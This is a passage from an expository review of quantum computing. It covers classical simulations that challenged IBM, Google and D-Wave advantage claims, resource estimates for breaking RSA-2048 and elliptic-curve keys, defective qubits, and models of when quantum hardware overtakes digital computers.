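In August, a few weeks after IBM announced the circuit, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) simulated it on classical hardware. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* reports the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published, which took 37.3 minutes to calculate on 256 GPUs.

Manabe and colleagues used a tensor network, which represents a circuit as many small tables of numbers. The computer multiplies these tables together to get a probability, and the largest intermediate table determines how much memory it needs. Following all 70 qubits through time would take a table of 2^70 entries. But the qubits sat on a line and each interacted only with its neighbours, so they swept along the line from one end to the other instead. Any two neighbours shared only 35 gates, one in every second layer, so the largest table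 had 2^35 entries and fitted in the memory of eight GPUs. The T gates did not increase the memory needed, because each acts on one qubit and merges into an existing table.

This calculation scored IBM's samples but did not draw new ones. Manabe and colleagues estimate that drawing samples as noisy as IBM's would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes for the quantum run. Their calculation also confirmed that the processor had worked as described, since the scores implied a fidelity of about 0.35, above IBM's certified minimum of 0.284 for that circuit.

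The experimenters then joined the ends of the line into a ring, and Manabe and colleagues joined the revised paper as co-authors. A sweep along a ring must cut it in two places, which roughly squares the size of the largest table. The team posted the new 64-qubit circuit on the tracker on 11 September. In an entry opened eleven days later, K. Renaud also computed the exact probabilities of that circuit's samples.

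The remaining task was to draw samples digitally. In November, Qiu and colleagues did this on a single server with eight GPUs, both for this circuit and for an earlier 70-qubit one. The earlier circuit had no T gates inside and was difficult because of how its qubits were measured at the end.

| Circuit | Machine | Samples | Time | Fidelity | XEB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates inside | IBM processor | 1,726 | 1,950 s | 0.37 | 0.47 |
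| 70 qubits, no T gates inside | Eight GPUs | 1,726 | 1,265 s | Exact, apart from rounding | 1.03 (two batches) |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | IBM processor | 1,389 | 870 s | At least 0.349 | 0.39 |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | Eight GPUs | 1,389 | 864 s | At least 0.908 | 1.01 |

The experimenters had estimated that the first circuit would take digital computers up to 10^25 seconds. Qiu and colleagues found that the circuit's strong entanglement makes it easier to simulate digitally. If the qubits are divided into suitable halves, the two halves are as entangled as they can be, so the results from one half are uniformly random bits, which a random-number generator can supply. Once those bits are fixed, a table of 2^35 entries gives the probabilities for the other half.

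For the second circuit, they drew the first 44 bits of each string at random and calculated the probability of every possible completion. This method is approximate, so they recalculated 64 of the samples at higher precision to certify the fidelity. With only 64 recalculated samples, even a perfect sampler could not have been certified above 0.911.

### Why the hard gates came late

Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to the checks. Mathematically, a T gate is a combination of doing nothing and flipping the phase, so it disturbs any check that would detect a phase flip at the same point. The team could therefore put T gates only where no check would detect a phase flip.

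Such points are rare early in the circuit. Each check is measured at the end, and the further back one traces the errors that would trigger it, the more qubits they can occur on. In the 70-qubit circuit that IBM announced, T gates could be placed at between 3% and 7% of positions in each of the first 59 layers, and at 89% in the last layer. In the 64-qubit circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50.

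A T gate late in the circuit lengthens the digital calculation slightly but doesn't enlarge its largest table, because few gates remain to spread its effect to other qubits. Qiu and colleagues tested this by moving 36 of the T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks. In a quick search for the best order of calculation, the largest table grew from 2^39 to 2^54 entries, a factor of about 30,000.

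Qiu and colleagues show that a circuit one can check this way isn't necessarily easy to simulate. They construct circuits with any number of permitted T gates and no loss of certified fidelity. In random circuits about as deep as they are wide, few early positions were open to T gates, but gates placed there could still make simulation require much more computation. The early region closed almost completely only when the depth was one and a half times the width. However, a large table in their method doesn't prove that a circuit is hard to simulate by other methods.

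On 10 November, within a week of their entry for the 64-qubit circuit, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. The best order of calculation that Qiu and colleagues found for it needs a table of 2^61 entries, which is too large for them to handle. The new circuit has seven checks, down from 12, and a certified fidelity of 0.162, down from 0.349. That fits their explanation, but two circuits are too few to establish a trade-off.

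### Random circuits without a certificate

Ordinary random circuits don't have this weakness, since they have no checks to accommodate. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports running one on IBM's Nighthawk, a 120-qubit chip whose qubits form a square grid. The BlueQubit team used 78 qubits and 1,330 two-qubit gates, and collected a million samples in 22 seconds. The team estimates that the supercomputer Frontier would need 1,200 years.

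The fidelity was only 0.00018. Under the usual model of noise, this is as if 180 of every million strings had been drawn correctly and the rest at random. The researchers could not check the samples directly, because Frontier would need about 1,500 years to compute a single probability by the method they assumed. Instead they estimated the fidelity by running circuits forwards and then backwards, and again by dividing the chip into patches small enough to simulate. The two estimates agreed.

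The 1,200-year estimate favors the supercomputer by assuming unlimited memory, when the calculation would need more than 200 million times as much as Frontier has. Of the methods the researchers evaluated that could work within Frontier's memory, the fastest would take 290 million years. But the researchers say their figures are not lower limits. They did not estimate the effect of several known shortcuts, such as reusing work between samples or calculating only approximately.

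The 2019 experiment shows roughly how much such shortcuts can matter. The team's main formula, which also assumes unlimited memory, gives 11 days on Frontier for the 2019 task and 2.7 million years for the Nighthawk circuit. Digital computers eventually finished the 2019 task in less than 200 seconds, so the formula's estimate was too high by a factor of at least several thousand. With a similar correction, the Nighthawk circuit would still take Frontier many years. The same formula gives 200 trillion years for a 98-qubit experiment with a fidelity of 0.045 on Quantinuum's Helios. The quantum lead in random-circuit sampling therefore looks much safer than it did in 2019, although the samples have no known use.

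### Simulating physics

There is a stronger case that experiments simulating a physical process are useful. The best-supported example is Google's 2025 Quantum Echoes experiment, run on the Willow chip. The processor runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit in reverse and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the qubits would return to their starting state, so the result shows how far the disturbance has spread. Physicists call this quantity an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). In the second-order version, the processor runs the circuit forwards and backwards twice.

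The outcome is a single number rather than a collection of random strings, so another good quantum computer should get the same result. For second-order echoes on 65 qubits, Google estimated that a supercomputer would be more than 13,000 times slower at similar accuracy. *Quantum Advantage*, a review by Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), gives the times as 2.1 hours for the processor and an estimated 3.2 years for the supercomputer.

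Digital methods have made progress on first-order echoes, the simpler version. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, report that one method reproduced first-order echoes on up to 40 qubits, and expect it to handle 95 with a large but realistic amount of computing. In November, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) presented an efficient algorithm for first-order echoes on a line of qubits. Neither result overturns Google's claim, which concerns second-order echoes on a two-dimensional grid. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), one method for first-order echoes breaks down at higher orders because higher-order echoes are much more sensitive to correlated noise, so the method's approximation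 no longer works.

Bermejo and colleagues also tested belief propagation, a technique for compressing tensor networks that had helped refute earlier claims, including one that IBM made in 2023 for a 127-qubit simulation of a magnet. With moderate computing resources, the method failed on echoes of only 23 qubits. This result supports the claim but does not independently confirm it, because the team worked at Google and tested only one family of methods.

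D-Wave's 2025 claim to have simulated certain magnets in a way that digital computers could not match is more contested. The company builds quantum annealers, which let a network of qubits evolve while the strengths of the interactions change. This makes them well suited to simulating such magnets. Other groups have since applied several tensor-network methods, including belief propagation, to the same experiment, and in March 2026 Kshetrimayum and colleagues described the claim as still under scrutiny. They work at Multiverse Computing, which sells software based on tensor networks, so they have a commercial interest in digital methods. Even if D-Wave's claim holds up, it would be weak evidence about machines that run sequences of gates, since an annealer of this kind cannot run Shor's algorithm.

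Two other physics claims accompanied IBM's July announcement. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a simulation on up to 74 qubits by the company Qedma and its partners, and one on 56 qubits by the company Algorithmiq. In both cases the leading digital methods disagreed with one another, so there was no reliable answer to check the quantum results against. The teams relied on agreement between different processors and methods of error mitigation. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the quantum results are right, but disagreement among today's digital methods doesn't show that a better digital method is impossible.

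### From contests to useful work

The contests are good evidence that hardware is improving. IBM's 64-qubit circuit had 2,336 two-qubit gates between its data qubits, and the samples that survived the checks had a fidelity above one third, compared with about 0.002 in Google's 2019 experiment. The responses from digital computing do not negate this progress, and in IBM's case they confirmed it.

But these contests tolerate a great deal of error. Under the much stricter QUOPS benchmark, an IBM chip got its best result with only six qubits. The Nighthawk experiment could use 78 because a fidelity of 0.018% was enough. Factoring a key requires a correct answer from a far longer program, which can't be obtained by collecting a million samples that are nearly all noise.

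The digital computer also faces a harder task than it would in ordinary work, because it has to imitate the quantum processor. A chemist who wants the energy of a molecule doesn't need to reproduce a quantum circuit and can use any approximation that is good enough. Google's factor of 13,000 therefore can't be carried over to chemistry. In a second paper, the Quantum Echoes team showed on small systems that echoes can help to work out the shape of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. Nobody has yet done this with a circuit too hard for digital computers to simulate.

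Finally, the comparisons measure time and leave out the price of both machines. IBM's processor and a single server with eight GPUs took almost exactly the same time on the 64-qubit circuit, so that result gives no reason to buy the quantum computer. All these processors also ran at the full speed of their physical qubits. Error correction would slow them so much that even a large lead could disappear in useful work.

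## How large a machine useful problems need

No existing machine can run a program that needs full error correction, so researchers make resource estimates, which are calculations of how large and how fast a machine would have to be. The best-studied estimate is for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key. The estimated number of physical qubits needed fell from about a billion in 2010 to under a million in 2025, and several designs from 2026 need 100,000 or fewer. Most of the fall came from better algorithms and error-correcting codes, but the latest designs also rely on hardware that nobody has built.

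### From algorithm to physical qubits

Every estimate of the machine size needed rests on assumptions about the hardware. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) assumes a square grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours. It also assumes that one gate in a thousand fails, a round of error correction takes one microsecond, and the control system needs 10 microseconds to react to a measurement.

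The algorithm determines how many logical qubits and resource-intensive gates, such as Toffoli gates, a computation needs. Until 2024, every known version of Shor's algorithm needed at least 1.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher then showed how to do the arithmetic in small pieces and keep only an approximate total, which reduced the requirement to little more than half a logical qubit per bit. But their version used 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in an earlier design. Gidney reorganised the arithmetic and cut the count to 6.5 billion, with about 1,400 logical qubits. Those 6.5 billion gates are spread over about nine runs, since each run yields only part of the answer, so a single run has about 700 million.

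The length of a run determines how reliable the logical qubits must be. Gidney allows for 1,600 logical qubits running for 12 hours at a million rounds per second, which gives 6.9 × 10^13 chances for a logical error. If the probability of an error is 10^-15 at each chance, about 93% of runs finish without one. Gidney's projections for the surface code reach that rate at distance 25, while the rough rule given earlier would require 27. At distance 25, each logical qubit takes up 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical qubits, including some spacing between logical qubits.

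Most of the logical qubits are idle for most of the run, and Gidney stores the idle ones more densely. Extra checks across groups of surface-code patches catch errors that a single patch would miss, so each patch can be smaller. With this method, an idle logical qubit needs only 430 physical qubits.

The machine also needs a steady supply of magic states for the Toffoli gates. Each factory first grows T states with an error of about 10^-7, then combines eight of them into one Toffoli state with an error below 10^-12. A factory takes about 150 microseconds per Toffoli state, so six factories produce one every 25 microseconds.

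| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for idle qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

(Gidney's own formula gives 152 active qubits, not 131. The difference would add about 28,000 physical qubits, which still fits within the million that Gidney quotes to leave some slack.)

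The speed depends largely on the supply of magic states. The largest additions use 32 of them, which takes 0.8 milliseconds, and clearing away temporary values can take just as long. Gidney rounds the sum up to 2 milliseconds. Adding up all the operations gives 12.07 hours per run, or 4.63 days for an average of 9.2 runs. Repeating the runs ruined by logical errors brings the total to 4.96 days.

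Storage takes up 61% of this machine and the factories only about 11%, so a denser way to store idle qubits would shrink it the most. Gidney saw no way to cut the total by another factor of ten under the same hardware assumptions, but the 2026 designs use different ones.

### The estimates since 2010

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) puts the 2010 estimate for factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer at about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million, under hardware assumptions that Gidney used again in 2025.

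The newer designs differ mainly in their codes and hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) replaces the surface code with qLDPC codes, which need links between more distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses still denser qLDPC codes on neutral atoms, which can move to wherever they need to interact. Xue and Covey also use atoms, but divide them among six processors and a memory. Pappalardo and colleagues use cat qubits.

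| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Runtime | Physical error rate | Time per round | Links between qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early surface-code designs, about 2010 | About 1 billion | About 10 days (inferred) | Comparable to 2019 | Comparable to 2019 | Comparable to 2019 |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 µs | Neighbours on a grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | 897,864 | 5 days | 0.1% | 1 µs | Neighbours on a grid |
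| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 µs | Within a block of limited size |
| The same design, slow qubits | 9.5 million | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 ms | Within a block of limited size |
| The same design, slow but more accurate qubits | 2.7 million | 1 month | 0.01% | 1 ms | Within a block of limited size |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026, smallest | 11,000 to 14,000 | Years | 0.1% | 1 ms | Across large blocks, by moving atoms |
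| Cain and colleagues, 2026, parallel | 102,000 | 97 days | 0.1% | 1 ms | Across large blocks, by moving atoms |
| Xue and Covey, 2026 | 500,000 | About 10% longer than on one undivided machine | 0.1% | About 1 ms | Moving atoms, plus links between modules |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 µs | Two-layer chip |

Qubit counts alone exaggerate the recent progress, because a smaller machine usually takes longer. A fairer measure is the number of qubits multiplied by the runtime. Pappalardo and colleagues put the early surface-code designs at about 10 billion qubit-days, which implies roughly ten days on a billion qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 machine needs about 6.7 million qubit-days. Gidney's 2025 machine needs about 4.5 million, because the qubit count fell by a factor of 22 but the runtime rose by a factor of 15. The fast version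 of Webster and colleagues' design needs about 3 million qubit-days.

The cat-qubit design needs only 70,000 qubit-days. Using that figure, Pappalardo and colleagues report that the estimated requirement fell by five orders of magnitude in fifteen years. It had already fallen by a factor of about 2,000 by 2025, under roughly constant assumptions about hardware. The remaining factor of about 60 depends heavily on the cat qubit, a new kind of qubit.

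The estimates are good evidence that factoring needs far less hardware than researchers thought in 2010. A shorter program, in particular, helps on any machine. But the estimates don't show that anyone can build the hardware, and they give the number of qubits, not what those qubits would cost. Pappalardo and colleagues do not consider cost or energy use. A cat qubit may cost much more or less than a trapped atom, so the design with the fewest qubits may not be the cheapest. Most of the teams have a stake in the hardware or architecture they describe. Webster and colleagues work at Iceberg Quantum, Cain and colleagues at Oratomic, and most of Pappalardo's co-authors at Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits.

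### Trading qubits for time

A larger machine can solve the same problem faster. Pappalardo and colleagues compiled one configuration in full and extrapolated two others from it. The smallest has 21,188 cat qubits and takes eight days, while the largest has 610,530 and takes an hour and a quarter. The largest has 27 times as many qubits as the standard configuration but is 60 times as fast, so it uses fewer qubit-days. The smallest takes two and a half times as long as the standard configuration and saves only 6% of the qubits.

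Slower hardware needs more qubits because it has to do more work in parallel to finish in the same time. Webster and colleagues' design needs under 100,000 qubits to finish in a month if a round of error correction takes a microsecond. At a millisecond per round and the same error rate, it needs 9.5 million. Even with a tenth of the error rate, the slower machine needs 2.7 million qubits for a one-month run, or about a million for a three-month run.

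Magic states add to the number of physical qubits a machine needs, especially when its error-correction rounds are slow. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) consider a program that uses half a million T states, a kind of magic state, per second. Producing them at that rate takes about 25,000 physical qubits if each round lasts one microsecond, and 2.5 million if each round lasts 100 microseconds.

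The smallest neutral-atom designs avoid this overhead by doing almost everything in sequence. Cain and colleagues expect them to take about a hundred times longer for RSA than their designs for elliptic curves, the fastest of which needs 10 days, so RSA would take at least about three years. The paper's general rule of about 4d rounds per Toffoli gate, where d is the code distance, gives around 16 years for 6.5 billion gates at distance 20. A machine with 11,000 atoms would be an impressive demonstration, but too slow for most users. The 97-day version is more practical, though it needs about 102,000 atoms and relies on parallel logical operations whose benefit Cain and colleagues only project.

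### Which assumptions carry the savings

Most of the reduction in the qLDPC designs comes from denser storage. Xue and Covey's memory holds 1,280 idle logical qubits, the same number as Gidney's, using a code that stores 16 logical qubits in 510 data qubits at distance 24. Including check qubits, it needs about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with Gidney's 430. The whole memory takes 81,600 physical qubits instead of 550,400. Replacing only the memory in Gidney's design would cut the total from 897,864 physical qubits to about 429,000.

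Designs that use fewer qubits need more complicated wiring. In a surface code on a chip, each qubit connects to four neighbours. Babbush and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, note that one qLDPC design for superconducting chips needs seven connections per qubit, some of them over longer distances, and that nobody has yet demonstrated this on a device. They estimate that Webster and colleagues' design needs ten. They consider a planar machine with half a million qubits better understood and probably easier to build than a densely wired one with fewer than 100,000. Google makes planar chips, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is fair because extra connections can raise the error rate, which could cancel much of the saving in qubits.

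Decoding may be just as hard. Webster and colleagues assume that a fast machine reacts to measurements within 10 microseconds. Xue and Covey put the present decoding time for qLDPC codes at 30 to 100 milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer. They put it at about one millisecond for the surface code, on a single processor core. If a program had to wait 30 milliseconds after each of 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the waits alone would add up to about six years. Faster decoders are likely, but the estimates already depend on them.

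Computing on densely packed qubits is harder than storing them, because the machine has to act on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block. Xue and Covey write that nobody had demonstrated even the most basic qLDPC operations, so they use a qLDPC code only for memory and the surface code for their processors. Later simulations are more encouraging. In August, *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) described a new family of codes from Caltech and Oratomic that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. The researchers found two failures in 15 billion simulated logical operations.

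Most of the qubit saving in the cat-qubit design comes from a different assumption, that bit flips almost never happen. Pappalardo and colleagues also considered a version with a simple repetition code in place of their dense one. It needs 49,649 qubits and 2.67 days, which is still 18 times fewer qubits than Gidney's design, so the dense code contributes only about a factor of two. The dense version tolerates phase flips much better than bit flips. Doubling the phase-flip rate to 0.1% raises the count only to 25,673 qubits. If the qubits go only an hour without a bit flip, instead of a century, the machine needs another layer of code, which raises the count to about 45,000.

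The neutral-atom designs assume that builders can combine and scale up capabilities that have so far been shown only in separate experiments. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but did not compute with them. The largest fault-tolerant experiments used up to 500 qubits, with physical error rates at about half the threshold. Each round of error correction took several milliseconds, whereas Cain and colleagues assume one millisecond. Their logical error rates are also extrapolated, because errors as rare as the program requires can't be simulated directly.

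Nearly all the designs in the table assume a physical error rate of about 0.1%. The best processors roughly reach this rate on about a hundred qubits, according to *Quantum Computing*, a guide on the website PostQuantum.com. A code-breaking machine would have to maintain it continuously on hundreds to thousands of times as many qubits.

### Defective qubits

Averages also don't show how bad the worst components are. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's figure assumes a lattice with no defective qubits. If 1% of the qubits were defective, each of Gidney's distance-25 patches would contain 13 or 14 of them.

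*Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components* (Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of defects on one of IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk chips. In June, the chip's median two-qubit error rate was 0.28%, but the rate on its worst connections was as high as 17%. A standard distance-5 surface code would not fit on the chip without including defective parts, so the researchers compared ways of handling them.

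| Treatment of defects | Logical error per round |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.49% |
| Tell the decoder which parts are bad | 4.22% |
| Reroute checks around bad connections | 2.71% |
| Also leave out a bad data qubit | 1.62% |

These figures are for one type of stored state, and the gains for the other type were modest. Avoiding the bad parts works better than correcting for them, but doing so shrinks the code. The last treatment removed a row of qubits and lowered the distance to 4 against one type of error. Even then, the best distance-3 code on the chip had fewer errors. The larger code had fewer errors only for one type of state, and only after the researchers discarded runs in which qubits had probably leaked out of the two levels they are meant to use.

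A second test on the same chip used circuits that spread the checks over two rounds, which makes it easier to avoid particular components. Kim, Gicev and colleagues (2026), in *LUCI on IBM Hardware*, enlarged a code from distance 3 to 5 in one direction at a time. With the two-round circuits, logical bit flips fell by a factor of 1.75 and phase flips by 1.93, compared with 1.58 and 2.44 for the standard circuits. In the bit-flip test, the standard circuits had to use a connection with an error rate of about 15%, which the two-round circuits avoided. The two-round circuits take twice as long to complete a full set of checks.

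More connections per qubit also mean more parts that can fail. *Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (2026) models chips for the code with 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits. At the upper end of IBM's counts, such a chip has 3,168 Josephson junctions, which are key components of superconducting qubits and couplers. If 99.9% of junctions work and failures are independent, only about 4% of chips are perfect, and the average chip has about three dead checks. Dead checks usually do little damage. With the better of two schedules for making the checks, 91% of chips with three dead checks keep a certified distance of 10, compared with 11 for a perfect chip. But the model rejects any chip with a dead data qubit, which would be one in four chips at this yield.

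In theory, codes can tolerate much higher defect rates. *Accommodating Fabrication Defects on Floquet Codes with Minimal Hardware Requirements* finds that codes whose checks change from round to round can, on average, still reach any distance with up to about 13% of qubits defective, if the machine is large enough. Defects therefore look more like an added overhead than a fundamental barrier. The RSA estimates assume the same error rate throughout the machine, so the extra qubits needed to handle defects come on top of their qubit counts.

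Atoms of the same kind are identical and have no fabrication defects, but machines lose some during a computation and have to replace them. Xue and Covey estimate that replacing lost atoms and moving atoms long distances would together lengthen each logical step by about 50%, a slowdown their main result doesn't include.

### Elliptic curves and FeMoco

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic. Its keys are typically 256 bits long, so breaking one takes a much shorter program than factoring a 2,048-bit number. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit key would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On a planar superconducting machine with the same error rate as Gidney's, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes. The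 best earlier estimate was about 9 million physical qubits, for a photonic machine.

The team kept its circuits secret for security reasons and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that correctly performed the central arithmetic step on 9,000 random inputs. This supports the logical counts, but the estimates of physical qubits and runtime still depend on assumptions about the hardware.

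The other designs trade size against time, much as with RSA. Cain and colleagues need about 26,000 atoms and 10 days. Pappalardo and colleagues need 29,588 cat qubits and about an hour, which they regard as an upper limit because they reused operations designed for RSA. Babbush and colleagues suspect that elliptic-curve programs have more room to improve than RSA or chemistry programs, which researchers have studied for longer.

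Babbush and colleagues find a similar fall in estimates for FeMoco, the standard test molecule. The estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to calculate its lowest energy has dropped dramatically over the past decade, for both a smaller and a larger standard model of the molecule. By the QUOPS measure, the most efficient program for FeMoco is now only about a third larger than the one for RSA. Webster and colleagues use better codes to reduce the requirement for the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a material. For a 16-by-16 lattice, it falls from 940,000 physical qubits to 58,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. One run would take a few minutes on fast hardware and one to three days on slow hardware.

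A quantum computer just large enough to run the required program is worth much less in chemistry than in codebreaking, because chemists already have approximate methods on digital computers that may be faster or cheaper.

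## Models of when a quantum computer overtakes a digital one

A resource estimate gives the size of quantum computer that a problem needs, but not whether a digital computer would finish first. Several groups have built simple models to compare the two. The models weigh the steps a quantum algorithm saves against the slowdown factor C, which is the number of digital operations a user could buy for the price of one logical quantum operation, or run in the same time. In most versions, a quadratic speedup takes months or years of computing to overtake digital hardware, while a quartic speedup takes minutes or hours. That contrast is much more reliable than any date the models produce, because their values of C range from about a million to more than 10^16.

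### The tortoise and the hare

In Choi and colleagues' model, a quantum computer runs more slowly than a digital one but can finish first by using an algorithm that needs fewer steps. The problem must fit on the quantum computer, which sets a maximum problem size that rises as builders add qubits. The algorithm must also save enough steps to outweigh C. This sets a minimum problem size, which falls if quantum hardware improves faster than digital hardware. The quantum computer first has an economic advantage in the year when the two limits meet, and the range of suitable problems widens after that.

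If a digital algorithm takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n and a quantum algorithm takes g(n), the minimum size n* satisfies

f(n*) = C × g(n*)

For a search through N entries, ignoring small constants, this becomes N = C√N, so N* = C². If C = 10^6, N* is 10^12, the trillion-entry threshold given earlier.

The same formula gives the run time at the crossover, where the quantum search takes √N* = C steps. If each quantum step takes 10 microseconds, the search takes 10 seconds for C = 10^6 and about 116 days for C = 10^12. More generally, if the digital algorithm needs M^d steps where the quantum one needs M, the two take the same time at M = C^(1/(d−1)).

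| Speedup | Quantum steps at the crossover | Run if C = 10^6 | Run if C = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | C | 10 seconds | 116 days |
| Cubic (d = 3) | Square root of C | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Quartic (d = 4) | Cube root of C | 0.001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

These times assume that each step is a single logical operation. In practice, a step evaluates some function, such as the cost of a delivery route, which can take thousands of operations. With 10,000 operations per step and C = 10^12, the quadratic run grows to about 3,200 years and the quartic run to 17 minutes.

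Exponential speedups hardly depend on C at all. If the digital algorithm takes 2^n steps and the quantum one n³, the quantum computer wins from n = 36 when C = 10^6 and from n = 58 when C = 10^12. (The table by Choi and colleagues has 23 for the first case, because its values match e^n, although the caption gives 2^n.)

### Parallel digital hardware

Digital computers can divide a job among many processors. If a fraction α of the work has to run in sequence, P processors speed up the job by a factor of

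S = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/P)

Amdahl's law says that the sequential part of a job limits how much parallel processors can speed it up. A search has almost no sequential part, so a million processors make it nearly a million times faster. If 0.1% of a job is sequential, it can run at most 1,000 times faster, however many processors it uses.

The slowdown factor grows in proportion to S. A 3-gigahertz processor core completes 30,000 clock cycles in ten microseconds. If each cycle does the work of one quantum operation, C is about a million when the comparison is with 33 cores and about 10^12 when it is with 33 million cores.

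Splitting a search among quantum computers speeds it up only by about the square root of the number of machines. If k machines divide a list of N entries, each needs about √(N/k) steps, so a hundred machines finish ten times faster than one.

### Why quadratic speedups are unlikely to pay

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimate the time and qubits needed for a basic operation on a modest superconducting quantum computer. They assume a surface code of distance 30 and one microsecond per round of error correction. Making the magic state for a Toffoli gate then takes 170 microseconds and more than ten qubit-seconds (the number of qubits multiplied by the time they are in use). A few transistors can do the comparable digital operation in less than a nanosecond.

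Their most favourable case is a function that needs only 100 Toffoli gates, which they consider too few for any interesting problem. One call to the function takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one digital core. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer catches up with the single core after 2.4 hours. But a machine like this would probably need thousands of digital cores to decode its errors. If 3,000 cores worked on the original problem instead of decoding, the quantum computer would take about a year to catch up.

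The more realistic case is simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts those that make it worse less and less often. The test problem has 512 binary variables, with a random interaction between every pair. A quantum computer needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates and 440 milliseconds per step, while a digital core needs 7 nanoseconds, or about 21 clock cycles. One digital clock cycle therefore does the work of more than a hundred Toffoli gates.

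| Speedup | One core | 1,000 cores | A million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for annealing. The other two show what a better one would achieve.

Faster error correction shortens the crossover time for a quadratic speedup, which falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. Against 1,000 cores, Toffoli gates 10 times faster would cut the crossover time from 880 years to 8.8 years, gates 100 times faster to 32 days, and gates 1,000 times faster to 7.7 hours. Gidney's 2025 factoring design makes a Toffoli state every 25 microseconds, about seven times faster than Babbush and colleagues assumed, which would cut the 880 years to about 19. For trapped ions, Babbush and colleagues estimate 17 milliseconds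 per Toffoli gate, 100 times longer than on a chip, so the crossover would take 10,000 times as long.

The program would also be extremely long. At the crossover with 1,000 cores, the quadratic annealing run needs about 1.6 × 10^14 Toffoli gates, around 25,000 times as many as Gidney's program for a 2,048-bit key. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts broad practical advantage from machines that can run 10^9 to 10^12 operations, so this program would be far too long for them. With a quartic speedup, the run would need only about 10^7 Toffoli gates.

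Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reach a similar conclusion for a much larger quantum computer. They assume 10,000 logical qubits that can all work at once and interact with any other, at 10 microseconds per operation. No known error-correcting code allows this without a further slowdown. At the code distance they use, the computer would need about 19 million physical qubits. Most of these would make magic states, leaving room for only 21 circuits that multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Together, the circuits would do 10,500 multiplications per second, compared with 195 trillion for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020.

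They then calculate how many operations each function call can contain if the quantum computer is to overtake a digital one within a million seconds, or about 12 days. The digital computer is a single special-purpose chip with as many transistors as an A100. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 floating-point multiplications per call. Even if the function consisted of a single multiplication, the quantum computer would need about two months to overtake the chip. The limit rises to 45,800 multiplications with a cubic speedup and 2.8 million with a quartic one.

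For simple logical operations, the quadratic budget is 68, which Hoefler and colleagues consider too low for any non-trivial application. They therefore rule out current quantum algorithms for weather and climate simulation, Monte Carlo methods (which average over many random samples) and many approaches to training machine-learning models. Chemistry, materials science and codebreaking pass their test because quantum algorithms offer exponential speedups there on small amounts of data. The quadratic budget may be even lower than 68, because the calculation uses a quantum speed ten times higher than the one in the paper's table of speeds. Using the lower speed would give a budget below one.

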